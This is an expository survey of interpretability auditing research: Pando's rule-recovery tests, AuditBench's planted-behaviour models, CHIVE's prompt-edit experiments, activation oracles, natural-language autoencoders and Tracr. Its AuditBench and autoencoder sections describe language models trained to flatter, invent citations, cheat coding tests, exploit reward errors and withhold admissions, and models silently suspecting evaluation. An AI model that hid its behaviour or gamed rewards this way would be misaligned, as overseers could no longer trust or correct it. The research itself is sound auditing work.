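If a model reveals its rule when someone asks, an auditor who uses an interpretability tool may credit the tool with a discovery that a simple question would have produced. The *Pando* team calls this the elicitation confounder. They also proved a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the queries and answers an auditor has seen, $V$ the model's stated explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the highest accuracy that any predictor of $Y$ could reach with the given information, then

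$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer to someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. If a truthful explanation already determines the answer, $I$ is zero and no tool can improve the best prediction. If the tool adds 0.02 nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), accuracy can rise by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. The limit is loose for very informative tools. When a tool's output fully determines an answer that was previously a coin toss, the limit is 59 points, but accuracy can only rise by 50.

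The limit also assumes an ideal predictor. A real one may benefit from a tool that only clarifies what the examples already imply, or do worse because the tool's output is long and confusing. No agent in the main experiment received both a tool's output and the model's explanation, so the experiment can show that a truthful explanation is more useful than a tool, but not whether the tool adds anything to it.

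### One model through the test

For each model, the researchers generate 100 inputs, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. They give the language model GPT-5.1 ten of these inputs, the model's answers to them, and one tool's output for them. GPT-5.1 writes its best guess at the rule the model follows. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to the other 90 inputs, and the score is the share of its predictions that match the model's answers.

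*How to train your model organism* repeated this procedure on a car-buying model whose tree uses fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The tool was relevance patching (RelP), a refined form of gradient attribution that gives every field an importance score. In one run, GPT-5.1 concluded that the model buys cars with a cloth interior if they cost less than $80,000, and cars with a leather interior if they cost less than $60,000 and do under 30 miles per gallon. This rule correctly predicted 87% of the unseen answers.

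Price plays no part in the real tree, and the rule leaves out horsepower. To measure such errors, the *Pando* team uses field F1, which combines precision (the share of the named fields that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct fields that the rule names). This rule names three fields, two of them correct, and the tree has three fields, so

$$\text{precision} = \tfrac23,\qquad \text{recall} = \tfrac23,\qquad F_1 = \frac{2\times\frac23\times\frac23}{\frac23+\frac23} = \tfrac23 \approx 0.67.$$

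GPT-5.1 gave a different rule in each of five runs on this model:

| Fields in the written rule | Precision | Recall | Field F1 | Accuracy on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior, price, fuel economy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Interior, price | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 77% |
| Interior, price (other thresholds) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 76% |
| Fuel economy | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 57% |
| Interior, condition, drivetrain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 47% |

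The rule based on fuel economy has a higher F1 than the two based on interior and price, but it predicts the model's answers much less accurately. F1 ignores thresholds and counts every field in a tree equally, whereas accuracy depends on the thresholds and on how much each field affects the answer.

### Results with and without explanations

The team compared several sources of information. To elicit an explanation, they started the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then let it continue for ten tokens (words or parts of words). The gradient method computes the gradient of the difference between the model's "yes" and "no" scores with respect to each input word, then adds up the gradient sizes for the words in each field. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into words, as if that layer were the last. A related method lists the words whose input representations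 are most similar to those activations. The SAE method lists the features with the most influence on the answer, each with an automatically written label. Circuit tracing graphs how such features influence one another and the output.

These are the averages over all depths and scenarios, in per cent:

| Information besides the ten answers | Accuracy: no explanation | Accuracy: truthful | Accuracy: false | F1: no explanation | F1: truthful | F1: false |
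|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Elicited explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Similar words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
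| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |

Truthful explanations gave the best results, though relevance patching came within 2.4 points on accuracy. The ten-token limit probably made the explanations less useful, because a reason with three or four conditions doesn't fit. False explanations lowered accuracy below that of the examples alone. GPT-5.1 put false fields into its rule in 21.8% of the possible cases, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

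Relevance patching's results hardly depended on the type of explanation, and it beat the examples alone by 3.7 to 6.4 points. It was ahead in all three scenarios in the no-explanation group. Its lead was only 2.2 points on a separate set of car-buying models trained and tested with one fixed wording.

The other white-box tools added no reliable gain. The 90% confidence intervals for accuracy are about two points either way, so a one-point gain could have gone undetected. Most of this uncertainty arises because some trees are harder than others. Since every method was tested on the same models and queries, comparing methods model by model would detect smaller differences.

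### Tree depth and the number of queries

A depth-4 tree has 16 leaves, so ten queries cannot reach all of them. If every leaf is equally likely, about 48% of new inputs will end at a leaf that one of the queries also reached. An agent that knew every field and threshold in the tree, and guessed on the remaining inputs, would therefore be right about 74% of the time. The table gives this rough limit for each depth, alongside the results for models without explanations, in per cent:

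| Depth | Limit with known fields and thresholds | Accuracy: relevance patching | Accuracy: examples alone | F1: relevance patching | F1: examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 98.6 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 97 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 87 | 70.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 74 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 34.0 |

At depth 4, relevance patching improved F1 by almost 23 points but accuracy by less than four. GPT-5.1 can use importance scores to identify which fields matter, but not to determine the thresholds or the answers at leaves that no query reached. Even with relevance patching, the written rules at this depth included only 46% of the correct fields on average, though 81% of the fields they included were correct.

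Tools helped most when queries were scarce. With three queries instead of ten, relevance patching outperformed using the examples alone by about 10 points in both the no-explanation and the false-explanation groups. The gap narrowed as queries rose to 50, but the methods' ranking stayed the same. Relevance patching therefore partly substitutes for queries, which are easy to run on most models.

The difficulty of a tree also depends on its leaves. *How to train your model organism* examined 20 depth-2 trees, ten of which gave exactly the same answers as a single-field rule. This happens because the team required roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers, which gives a depth-2 tree two leaves of each kind. If both yes leaves are on the same side of the first split, the second field makes no difference. The F1 scores account for this because the *Pando* team counted a field as correct only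 if changing it altered the output in more than 1% of cases.

### How relevance patching works

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This shows the component's effect directly but requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $n(x)$ is a component's activation on the original input and $n(x')$ its activation on the other, the estimated effect is

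$$\hat c(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate can be poor when the output is a strongly curved function of the activation, because a gradient describes only very small changes.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces $g$ with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the components that produced it. It calculates the coefficients by working backwards through the network, as for a gradient, but treats some quantities as constants. These include the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and the factor by which a normalization layer scales its inputs.

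To see the effect of the second rule, suppose two units have activations 3 and 4, and a normalization step divides both by their joint length, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The output is the first normalized value, $3/5=0.6$.

| | Unit with activation 3 | Unit with activation 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.128 | −0.096 | |
| Activation × gradient | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Coefficient with the length held constant | 0.2 | 0 | |
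| Activation × coefficient | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The gradient-based contributions cancel out, because doubling both activations would leave the output unchanged. If the length is held constant, the contributions add up to the actual output. Holding it constant ignores the second unit's effect on the length, but in a layer with thousands of units, each one usually has little effect on it.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and relevance patching with the results of full activation patching on eight language models, including Gemma-2-2B. The models had to work out who received an object in a sentence about two people. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Relevance patching is about as fast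 as attribution patching, but researchers have to choose rules for each type of layer.

*Pando* has no second input to copy activations from, so it uses only the modified backward pass. It measures the size of the result for each word and adds up these sizes within each field. The good correlations with activation patching therefore support this use only indirectly.

### Why the other tools did not help

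One model in *Pando* buys every used car and no new ones. For a used white BMW from 2016, relevance patching gave the highest score to the car's condition (7.9), followed by its price (6.8) and year (4.8). The logit lens produced mainly punctuation and variants of "yes". The most influential SAE features had labels such as code structure, artistic expression and legal standards, none of which would lead a reader to the car's condition.

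To study this more systematically, the team calculated an importance score for each field from each tool's output. For the logit lens, this was the score of the field's name. For SAEs, it was the sum of the features whose labels mentioned the field. The team then asked what explained the variation in these scores across 80 car-buying models. If a tool always scores brand high and colour low, whatever the model's rule, then which field is being scored explains most of the variation. If the tool scores a field high only when the model uses it, then whether the field is in the rule explains most of the variation.

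The table shows the variance explained by the field's identity, then what its value adds, and finally what membership of the rule adds:

| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
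| SAE, favouring rarer features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Pando concludes that gradients respond to what a model does with a field, while the other outputs mostly reflect how the model represents the task. This resembles the difference between a concept that can be decoded from a model and one the model uses. The results for relevance patching and gradients support the conclusion well, but those for SAEs depend heavily on the feature labels. The labels of the gradient-ranked features almost never mentioned a field, so nearly all the scores were zero and could not have varied with anything. The features may still have carried information about the decision despite their unhelpful labels.

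The table also favors relevance patching because it covers only the five fields with two possible values. The method adds up scores over tokens, and numbers usually take up more tokens, which can raise their scores. Averaged over the models that ignored each field, price, year and horsepower scored around 7, while brand scored 3. Condition averaged 9 in the models that used it, so a price that a model ignores can score nearly as high as a condition that a model uses. A separate test of all ten fields found that a field usually scored higher in models that used it than in models that didn't, but an auditor with only one model cannot make that comparison.

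### A search without internals

*Pando* also tests a method that uses neither a language model nor the trained model's activations. The method generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten known answers, and predicts new answers by a majority vote of the rest. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models without explanations, 76.3% for models with truthful explanations and 78.5% for models with false explanations.

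Averaged over the three groups, relevance patching and the tree search beat GPT-5.1 with examples alone by 4.9 and 3.0 points, respectively. Making better use of the same ten answers can therefore match much of the apparent benefit of white-box access. Plain gradients did no better than the search overall. However, the search benefits from relying on the fact that the rule is a tree, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not know.

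For models without explanations, the search was worse than relevance patching at finding the right fields, with an F1 of 68.0% compared with 78.4%. The importance scores therefore contain information about the fields that the search could not get from the answers. A better test of how much would be to combine the two methods, so that the search favours trees whose fields have high importance scores. Any improvement would then come from the model's internals.

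An auditor who could choose the queries might not need either method, because comparing pairs of inputs that differ in one field would show which fields the model uses. Starting from a single input could miss fields that matter only in other branches of the tree, but starting from more inputs would reveal them. *Pando* rules this out by fixing the queries in advance. This makes the comparison between tools fair, but it also prevents black-box methods from using their most useful experiment.

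### Dependence on the reader

Every tool's score depends on how well GPT-5.1 interprets the tool's output. In one published example, the true fields were drivetrain, horsepower and colour, and these had the three highest average importance scores. But GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that used only drivetrain and colour, and this rule predicted 75% of the unseen answers. In this case, GPT-5.1 was prompted to start with a simple rule, and it stopped once the rule explained most of the examples.

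The team had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, look for improvements for about 25 hours. It tested 78 versions of the procedure, varying both the prompt and the information given to GPT-5.1. The best version combined relevance patching with elicited explanations and a list of simple candidate rules. On car-buying models without explanations, it was 82.7% accurate, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone, and the gains elsewhere were between one and two points. More than 45 other attempts, including some with SAE features, attention weights and probes, produced no improvement. This makes it less likely that a slightly better prompt would have made the other tools helpful, though it does not rule out a better way of using them.

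### Named fields and altered models

*Pando*'s inputs suit attribution well. Each field corresponds to a few specific words, and the researchers tell the method which words belong together. The words that convey a concept like food quality in a restaurant review don't come grouped this way. The researchers also assign the fields' values at random, so *Pando* has no suppressor variables, which attribution methods wrongly credited in the small networks, and no correlated fields like income and postcode. In *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* (2026), one of the researchers cites the close match between fields and words as a reason to trust the negative results more than the positive ones.

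The negative results are also limited because the SAEs and the circuit tracer's components came from the original Gemma model, and the team did not adapt them to the models it had trained. It left them unchanged partly to save costs and partly because training an SAE on relevant examples might leak additional answers. If training changed how a model represents cars, features learned beforehand may no longer fit.

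The training may also have harmed the models in ways that affect the tools. *How to train your model organism* tested 80 of the car-buying models that gave no explanations and found that their ordinary chat replies scored 86% as high as the original model's. The paper then trained new models on the same trees with a different technique, direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The new models kept more of their general abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most where these abilities recovered most. Changes in four measures of model quality accounted for 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement beyond what tree depth explained.

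One of these models based its answers mainly on the car's brand. After retraining, the word "BMW" moved up from an average rank of 23 to 8 in the logit lens's output for cars that the model rejected because of their brand, and the accuracy of the resulting rules rose from 56% to 76%. This fits the finding in *The Model Organism Lottery* that interpretability depends on the training method. It suggests that the logit lens's score in *Pando* is not a fixed property of the tool, though it doesn't show that the tool would match relevance patching on better-trained models.

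*Pando* had tested a simpler remedy, mixing general text into the training data, and reported that it didn't significantly help the other white-box tools. With web text mixed in, however, the logit lens reached 82.8% on trees up to depth 3, compared with 78.4% for the examples alone. The comparison covered only 60 models, so the difference may be due to chance, but the test is worth repeating with more models.

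The team argues that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That is reasonable if a tool can't interpret clearly labelled fields, but *Pando* isn't easier than a real audit in every respect. Each model learned an arbitrary rule through a small adjustment to its weights, such as rejecting cars below a certain horsepower unless they are black. An SAE trained on ordinary text is unlikely to contain a feature for such a rule. It may do better with a concept that the model learned from millions of documents, such as whether a reviewer liked the food.

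## Planted behaviours and naturally occurring ones: AuditBench and CHIVE

Researchers test interpretability tools on planted behaviour because they then know the right answer, but they want to use the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. AuditBench (2026) gives an AI agent a model with a planted behaviour and measures how often the agent identifies it. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, 2026) takes odd answers from unaltered models and edits the prompts to find out what caused the answers. White-box tools helped on part of AuditBench but not on CHIVE.

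### Fourteen planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is flattering every user, another is inventing citations about AI safety, and a third is giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at the AI company Anthropic. For the third behaviour, the user's employer is a decision concept.

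Each behaviour has four models because the team used two methods to plant it and two strengths of further training to make models less likely to admit it. They planted the behaviour with either conversations or documents. The conversations were 3,000 chats that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The documents were 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have brought back the elicitation confounder from *Pando*. The team therefore gave every model the further training, either milder or stronger, which made such admissions much rarer.

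The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses. Another language model compares them with the true behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess matches. With 16 runs per model, each tool's overall success rate is calculated from 896 runs. One of ten guesses can match by luck, especially when the behaviour is a common fault like flattery, so the differences between tools are more informative than the rates.

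### Tools that put activations into words

Both studies tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and added the other model's activations there. If $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the one to explain, the new activation is

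$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as the oracle's own, regardless of where the added vector came from. The training data contained about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after an activation.

The team tried the oracle on 20 models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method, but it often guesses wrongly without expressing doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, in which case an auditor could read the text instead. One experiment in *Activation Oracles* controls for this by training models on invented biographies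 of 100 people, then giving the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. On open models the oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly, against 5% for an untrained oracle, so it recovered at least some information that was not in the text.

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild it from the description alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. A description can score well on this measure without being true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The Alignment Forum post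 *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder whose training began with implausible statements rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their autoencoder on a planted objective, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Agents with the autoencoder could find this root cause of the model's behaviour without searching the training data, while SAEs did not help. However, the autoencoder began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held what the model had learned about those errors. Its output may have drawn on this knowledge as well as on the activations it read.

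### Which tools found the planted behaviours

With chat alone, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were all black-box. In each, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the target's outputs at once. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the target continued plain text, 53.2% when it wrote messages from the user's side of a chat, and 51.6% when the helper supplied the opening words of the target's replies. When the agent had to write the inputs for these techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

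The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering vector. Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target:

| Behaviour planted with | Further training | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
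| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Much of the loss comes from steering models towards honesty, which made them confess to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate with this tool was only 22.3%. Without the tool, the white-box average for document models with milder training would be about 11 points above chat alone. If honesty steering did similar harm under the other three recipes, the remaining tools did about as well as chat alone on the models with stronger training.

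The best black-box result also depends partly on how the behaviour was planted. Plain-text continuation reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well write another one, but it would not do so for a habit that nobody had written about. On conversation models with stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A tool's success on one kind of planted model therefore does not reliably predict its success on another, even when the behaviour is the same.

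The scores also depend on the agent. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. For a model that cheats on coding tests, the SAE showed features about competitive programming, but the agent failed to follow them up. The agent also couldn't ask the oracle its own questions, because the team had run the oracle beforehand on 50 fixed prompts, always with the same question. A more capable agent with freer access might get more out of these tools.

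### From a strange answer to its cause

Karvonen and colleagues introduced CHIVE in *Would this change your answer?*. One of their examples is a short function in an animation script, `randomNum(max, min)`. It multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B, asked to explain the script, wrote that the result lies between 2 and 9. CHIVE traced the mistake in four steps:

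1. **Sample.** Gemma answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags the unexpected mistake, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it. Another model applies this question to every answer and finds the mistake in 26 of 30.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, typically in 10 to 15 different ways, and collects 30 new answers each time. Renaming the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, with the rest of the code unchanged, cuts the mistake to 1 in 30.
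4. **Verify.** A language model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The mistake persisted with the names `upper` and `lower` but not with `multiplier` and `offset`, so Gemma was apparently relying on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic. Like the counterfactual pairs in *CEBaB*, each edit gives a concept effect, measured here as a change in how often a behaviour occurs.

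The agent's written explanation may be incomplete, so Karvonen and colleagues score tools only against the measured effects. They turn each experiment into a claim that an edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. The `randomNum` edit changed the rate by 83 points, so its claim counts as true. With 30 answers per version, the standard error of a difference can reach 13 points, so the gap between the thresholds prevents many wrong labels. The false claims are plausible too, because they come from ideas the agent thought worth testing.

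### No gain from reading activations

A predictor then estimates the probability that each claim is true. In the baseline condition it sees only the claim and the transcript, which contains the prompt and the model's answer. In the other conditions it can also use one tool up to five times. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models as the predictor:

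| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's score clearly worse. The tools did not help on Qwen3-8B either, and allowing more or fewer tool uses did not change the result.

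The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but hardly ever the link between them. Among the 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions stated the cause for only three (0.6%). A language model made these judgements, though the team checked its positive findings by hand.

The predictor did use the tools. In one case, a user asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended one that cannot generate text. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma represented this limitation. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that a reminder to reply in natural language would not change the recommendation, and it lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

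In another case, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default did not matter. Overall, the autoencoder made the predictor more likely to expect no effect. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

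### Traces of narrow training

Planted behaviour may be easier to find because training on a single subject leaves an unusual trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly trained models with the originals. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then added this difference to the trained model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. With the difference added, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by giving a method for baking cakes.

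An agent with this information identified the general subject of training for 91% of the models. The best agent without it, which could query the models 50 times, did so for 39%. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no such trace.

The trace probably arises because every training example has the same subject, so a model can reduce its errors by always keeping that subject active. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace, the three models they examined got worse at predicting their special training data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text during training removed most of the trace.

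*The Model Organism Lottery* found mixing less reliable. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Planting the behaviour more realistically had a clearer effect. For some models, the researchers put the behaviour into the data for one stage of the original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. Oracles identified the behaviour in 10.8% of tests on these models, compared with 41.1% across all directly trained models, although both groups showed the behaviour about equally often.

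This supports the idea that tools find less when behaviours are planted in a way that resembles ordinary training. The evidence comes from models with about one billion parameters and three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The tools also compared each model with an earlier version, which an outside auditor may not have.

Legible traces explain less of the AuditBench results, because the white-box tools there did not compare the target model with the original Llama. For the models trained on conversations, half of the training data was ordinary chat, and white-box tools helped little or not at all, much as on CHIVE. Even on models trained on documents about themselves, the tools helped on average only after the milder version of the further training, and they lowered the success rate after the stronger version.

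### Finding an oddity and judging a cause

The studies also set different tasks. An AuditBench agent looks for anything strange about a model. Karvonen and colleagues note that planted content often appears in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt. If the word "moon" keeps appearing in descriptions of a model that is discussing something else, an auditor has a good lead.

A CHIVE predictor has to judge whether a particular feature of the prompt caused a particular response. The parameter names `max` and `min` are in the prompt, so an accurate description of the activations could mention them whether or not they caused the mistake. The tools can show that information can be decoded from the activations, but the predictor needs to know whether the model used it.

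The two studies differ in both the task and the origin of the behaviour, so comparing them cannot show which difference accounts for the tools' failure. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving AuditBench models the CHIVE task. For the model that praises Anthropic researchers, a predictor would judge whether removing the user's employer from the prompt would change the feedback. If activation oracles helped the predictor with planted behaviours but not with natural ones, that would be good evidence that the origin of the behaviour explains the failure.

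### What the transcript already gives away

A capable predictor can often guess the cause from the transcript. For example, anyone who knows programming will suspect misleading parameter names when a model gets a range wrong. The autoencoder's descriptions contained looser hints of a causal link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These hints alone scored 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript raised the score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information the predictor already had.

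Even the best predictor scored only about 0.82, which left room for the tools to help. Nobody knows how much they could have helped, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

Guessing can also make it harder to tell how much an interpretability method helped explain behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues later gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 named this cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The people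 who wrote the description knew the cause, which may have made it easier to guess. Even a correct guess needs evidence, and the early references to Russian gave the investigators a reason to check that part of the data.

### Reading and intervening

CHIVE allows tools that read activations but not tools that change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor could use them to approximate the experiment whose result it has to predict. Neither study tested gradient attribution, the most successful approach in *Pando*. This method estimates how the output depends on each part of the input, which is closer to what a CHIVE claim describes. The negative result therefore applies to three tools that describe activations, not to white-box methods in general.

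Researchers can also use the autoencoder itself to intervene on a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the experiment is some evidence that the autoencoder can identify a factor that an unaltered model uses, although the setting was artificial.

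For most questions like CHIVE's, an auditor who can run the model doesn't need a tool to predict the effect of an edit. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars, not counting running the model under study. Interpretability tools would be more useful where no clean edit exists, for example when a model may be behaving well because it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never voiced it. More realistic prompts generally reduced the signs, as expected if the autoencoder was detecting real suspicion. But a suspicion can be decodable without affecting the answer, so researchers would still have to suppress it and check whether the model behaves differently.

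## Transformers compiled from known programs: Tracr and InterpBench

Researchers have to build a model's computation themselves to know how it computes its answers as well as what those answers depend on. Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench trains a transformer to carry out the same steps with weights more like those of ordinary models. For both, the answer key lists every variable in the program and the part of the network that computes it.

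### Transformers and RASP

A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer reads these lists and adds its result to them. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, or MLPs, which process each token's list separately.

An attention layer contains one or more heads. For each position $i$, a head computes three short lists from the residual stream: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Its output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values at that position and all earlier ones:

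$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}v_j, \qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. Tokens whose keys match the query well get large weights, and tokens that match it equally well get equal weights.

RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, has operations that correspond to these layers. Its variables are sequences with one value per token. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP does, so `3*indices` is 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` marks which positions each token should use, and `aggregate` averages the values there. If `select` marks the first two positions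 for the third token, aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 gives that token 15.

### Compiling a program by hand

The following program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far equal "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, x, the variable `is_x` is 1, 0, 1. The selector marks position 1 for the first token, positions 1 and 2 for the second, and all three for the third. Averaging `is_x` over the marked positions gives 1, 1/2 and 2/3.

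To compile the program, we give every variable its own direction in the residual stream, which here simply means its own place in the list:

| Direction | Component that writes it | First token (x) | Second token (a) | Third token (x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token is "x" | Input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Token is "a" | Input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | Input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | First MLP | 1 | 0 | 1 |
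| `frac_prevs` | Second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The first MLP copies the first row into the direction for `is_x`. The weights of the head in the second attention layer make the current token and every earlier one match equally well, and the head uses `is_x` as the value. At the third token, each attention weight is 1/3, so the head writes $(1+0+1)/3 = 2/3$.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) uses the same program as its main example. The compiled model has 14 directions, 12 of which hold the input, including each token's position and a marker for the start of the text. It has four layers, but the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and are there only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate.

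Even this small model contains information it doesn't use. After the first MLP, the directions "token is x" and `is_x` hold the same numbers, but the head reads only `is_x`. A linear probe could use either direction equally well, but of the two, only `is_x` would affect the output if changed at that point.

### Tracr and TracrBench

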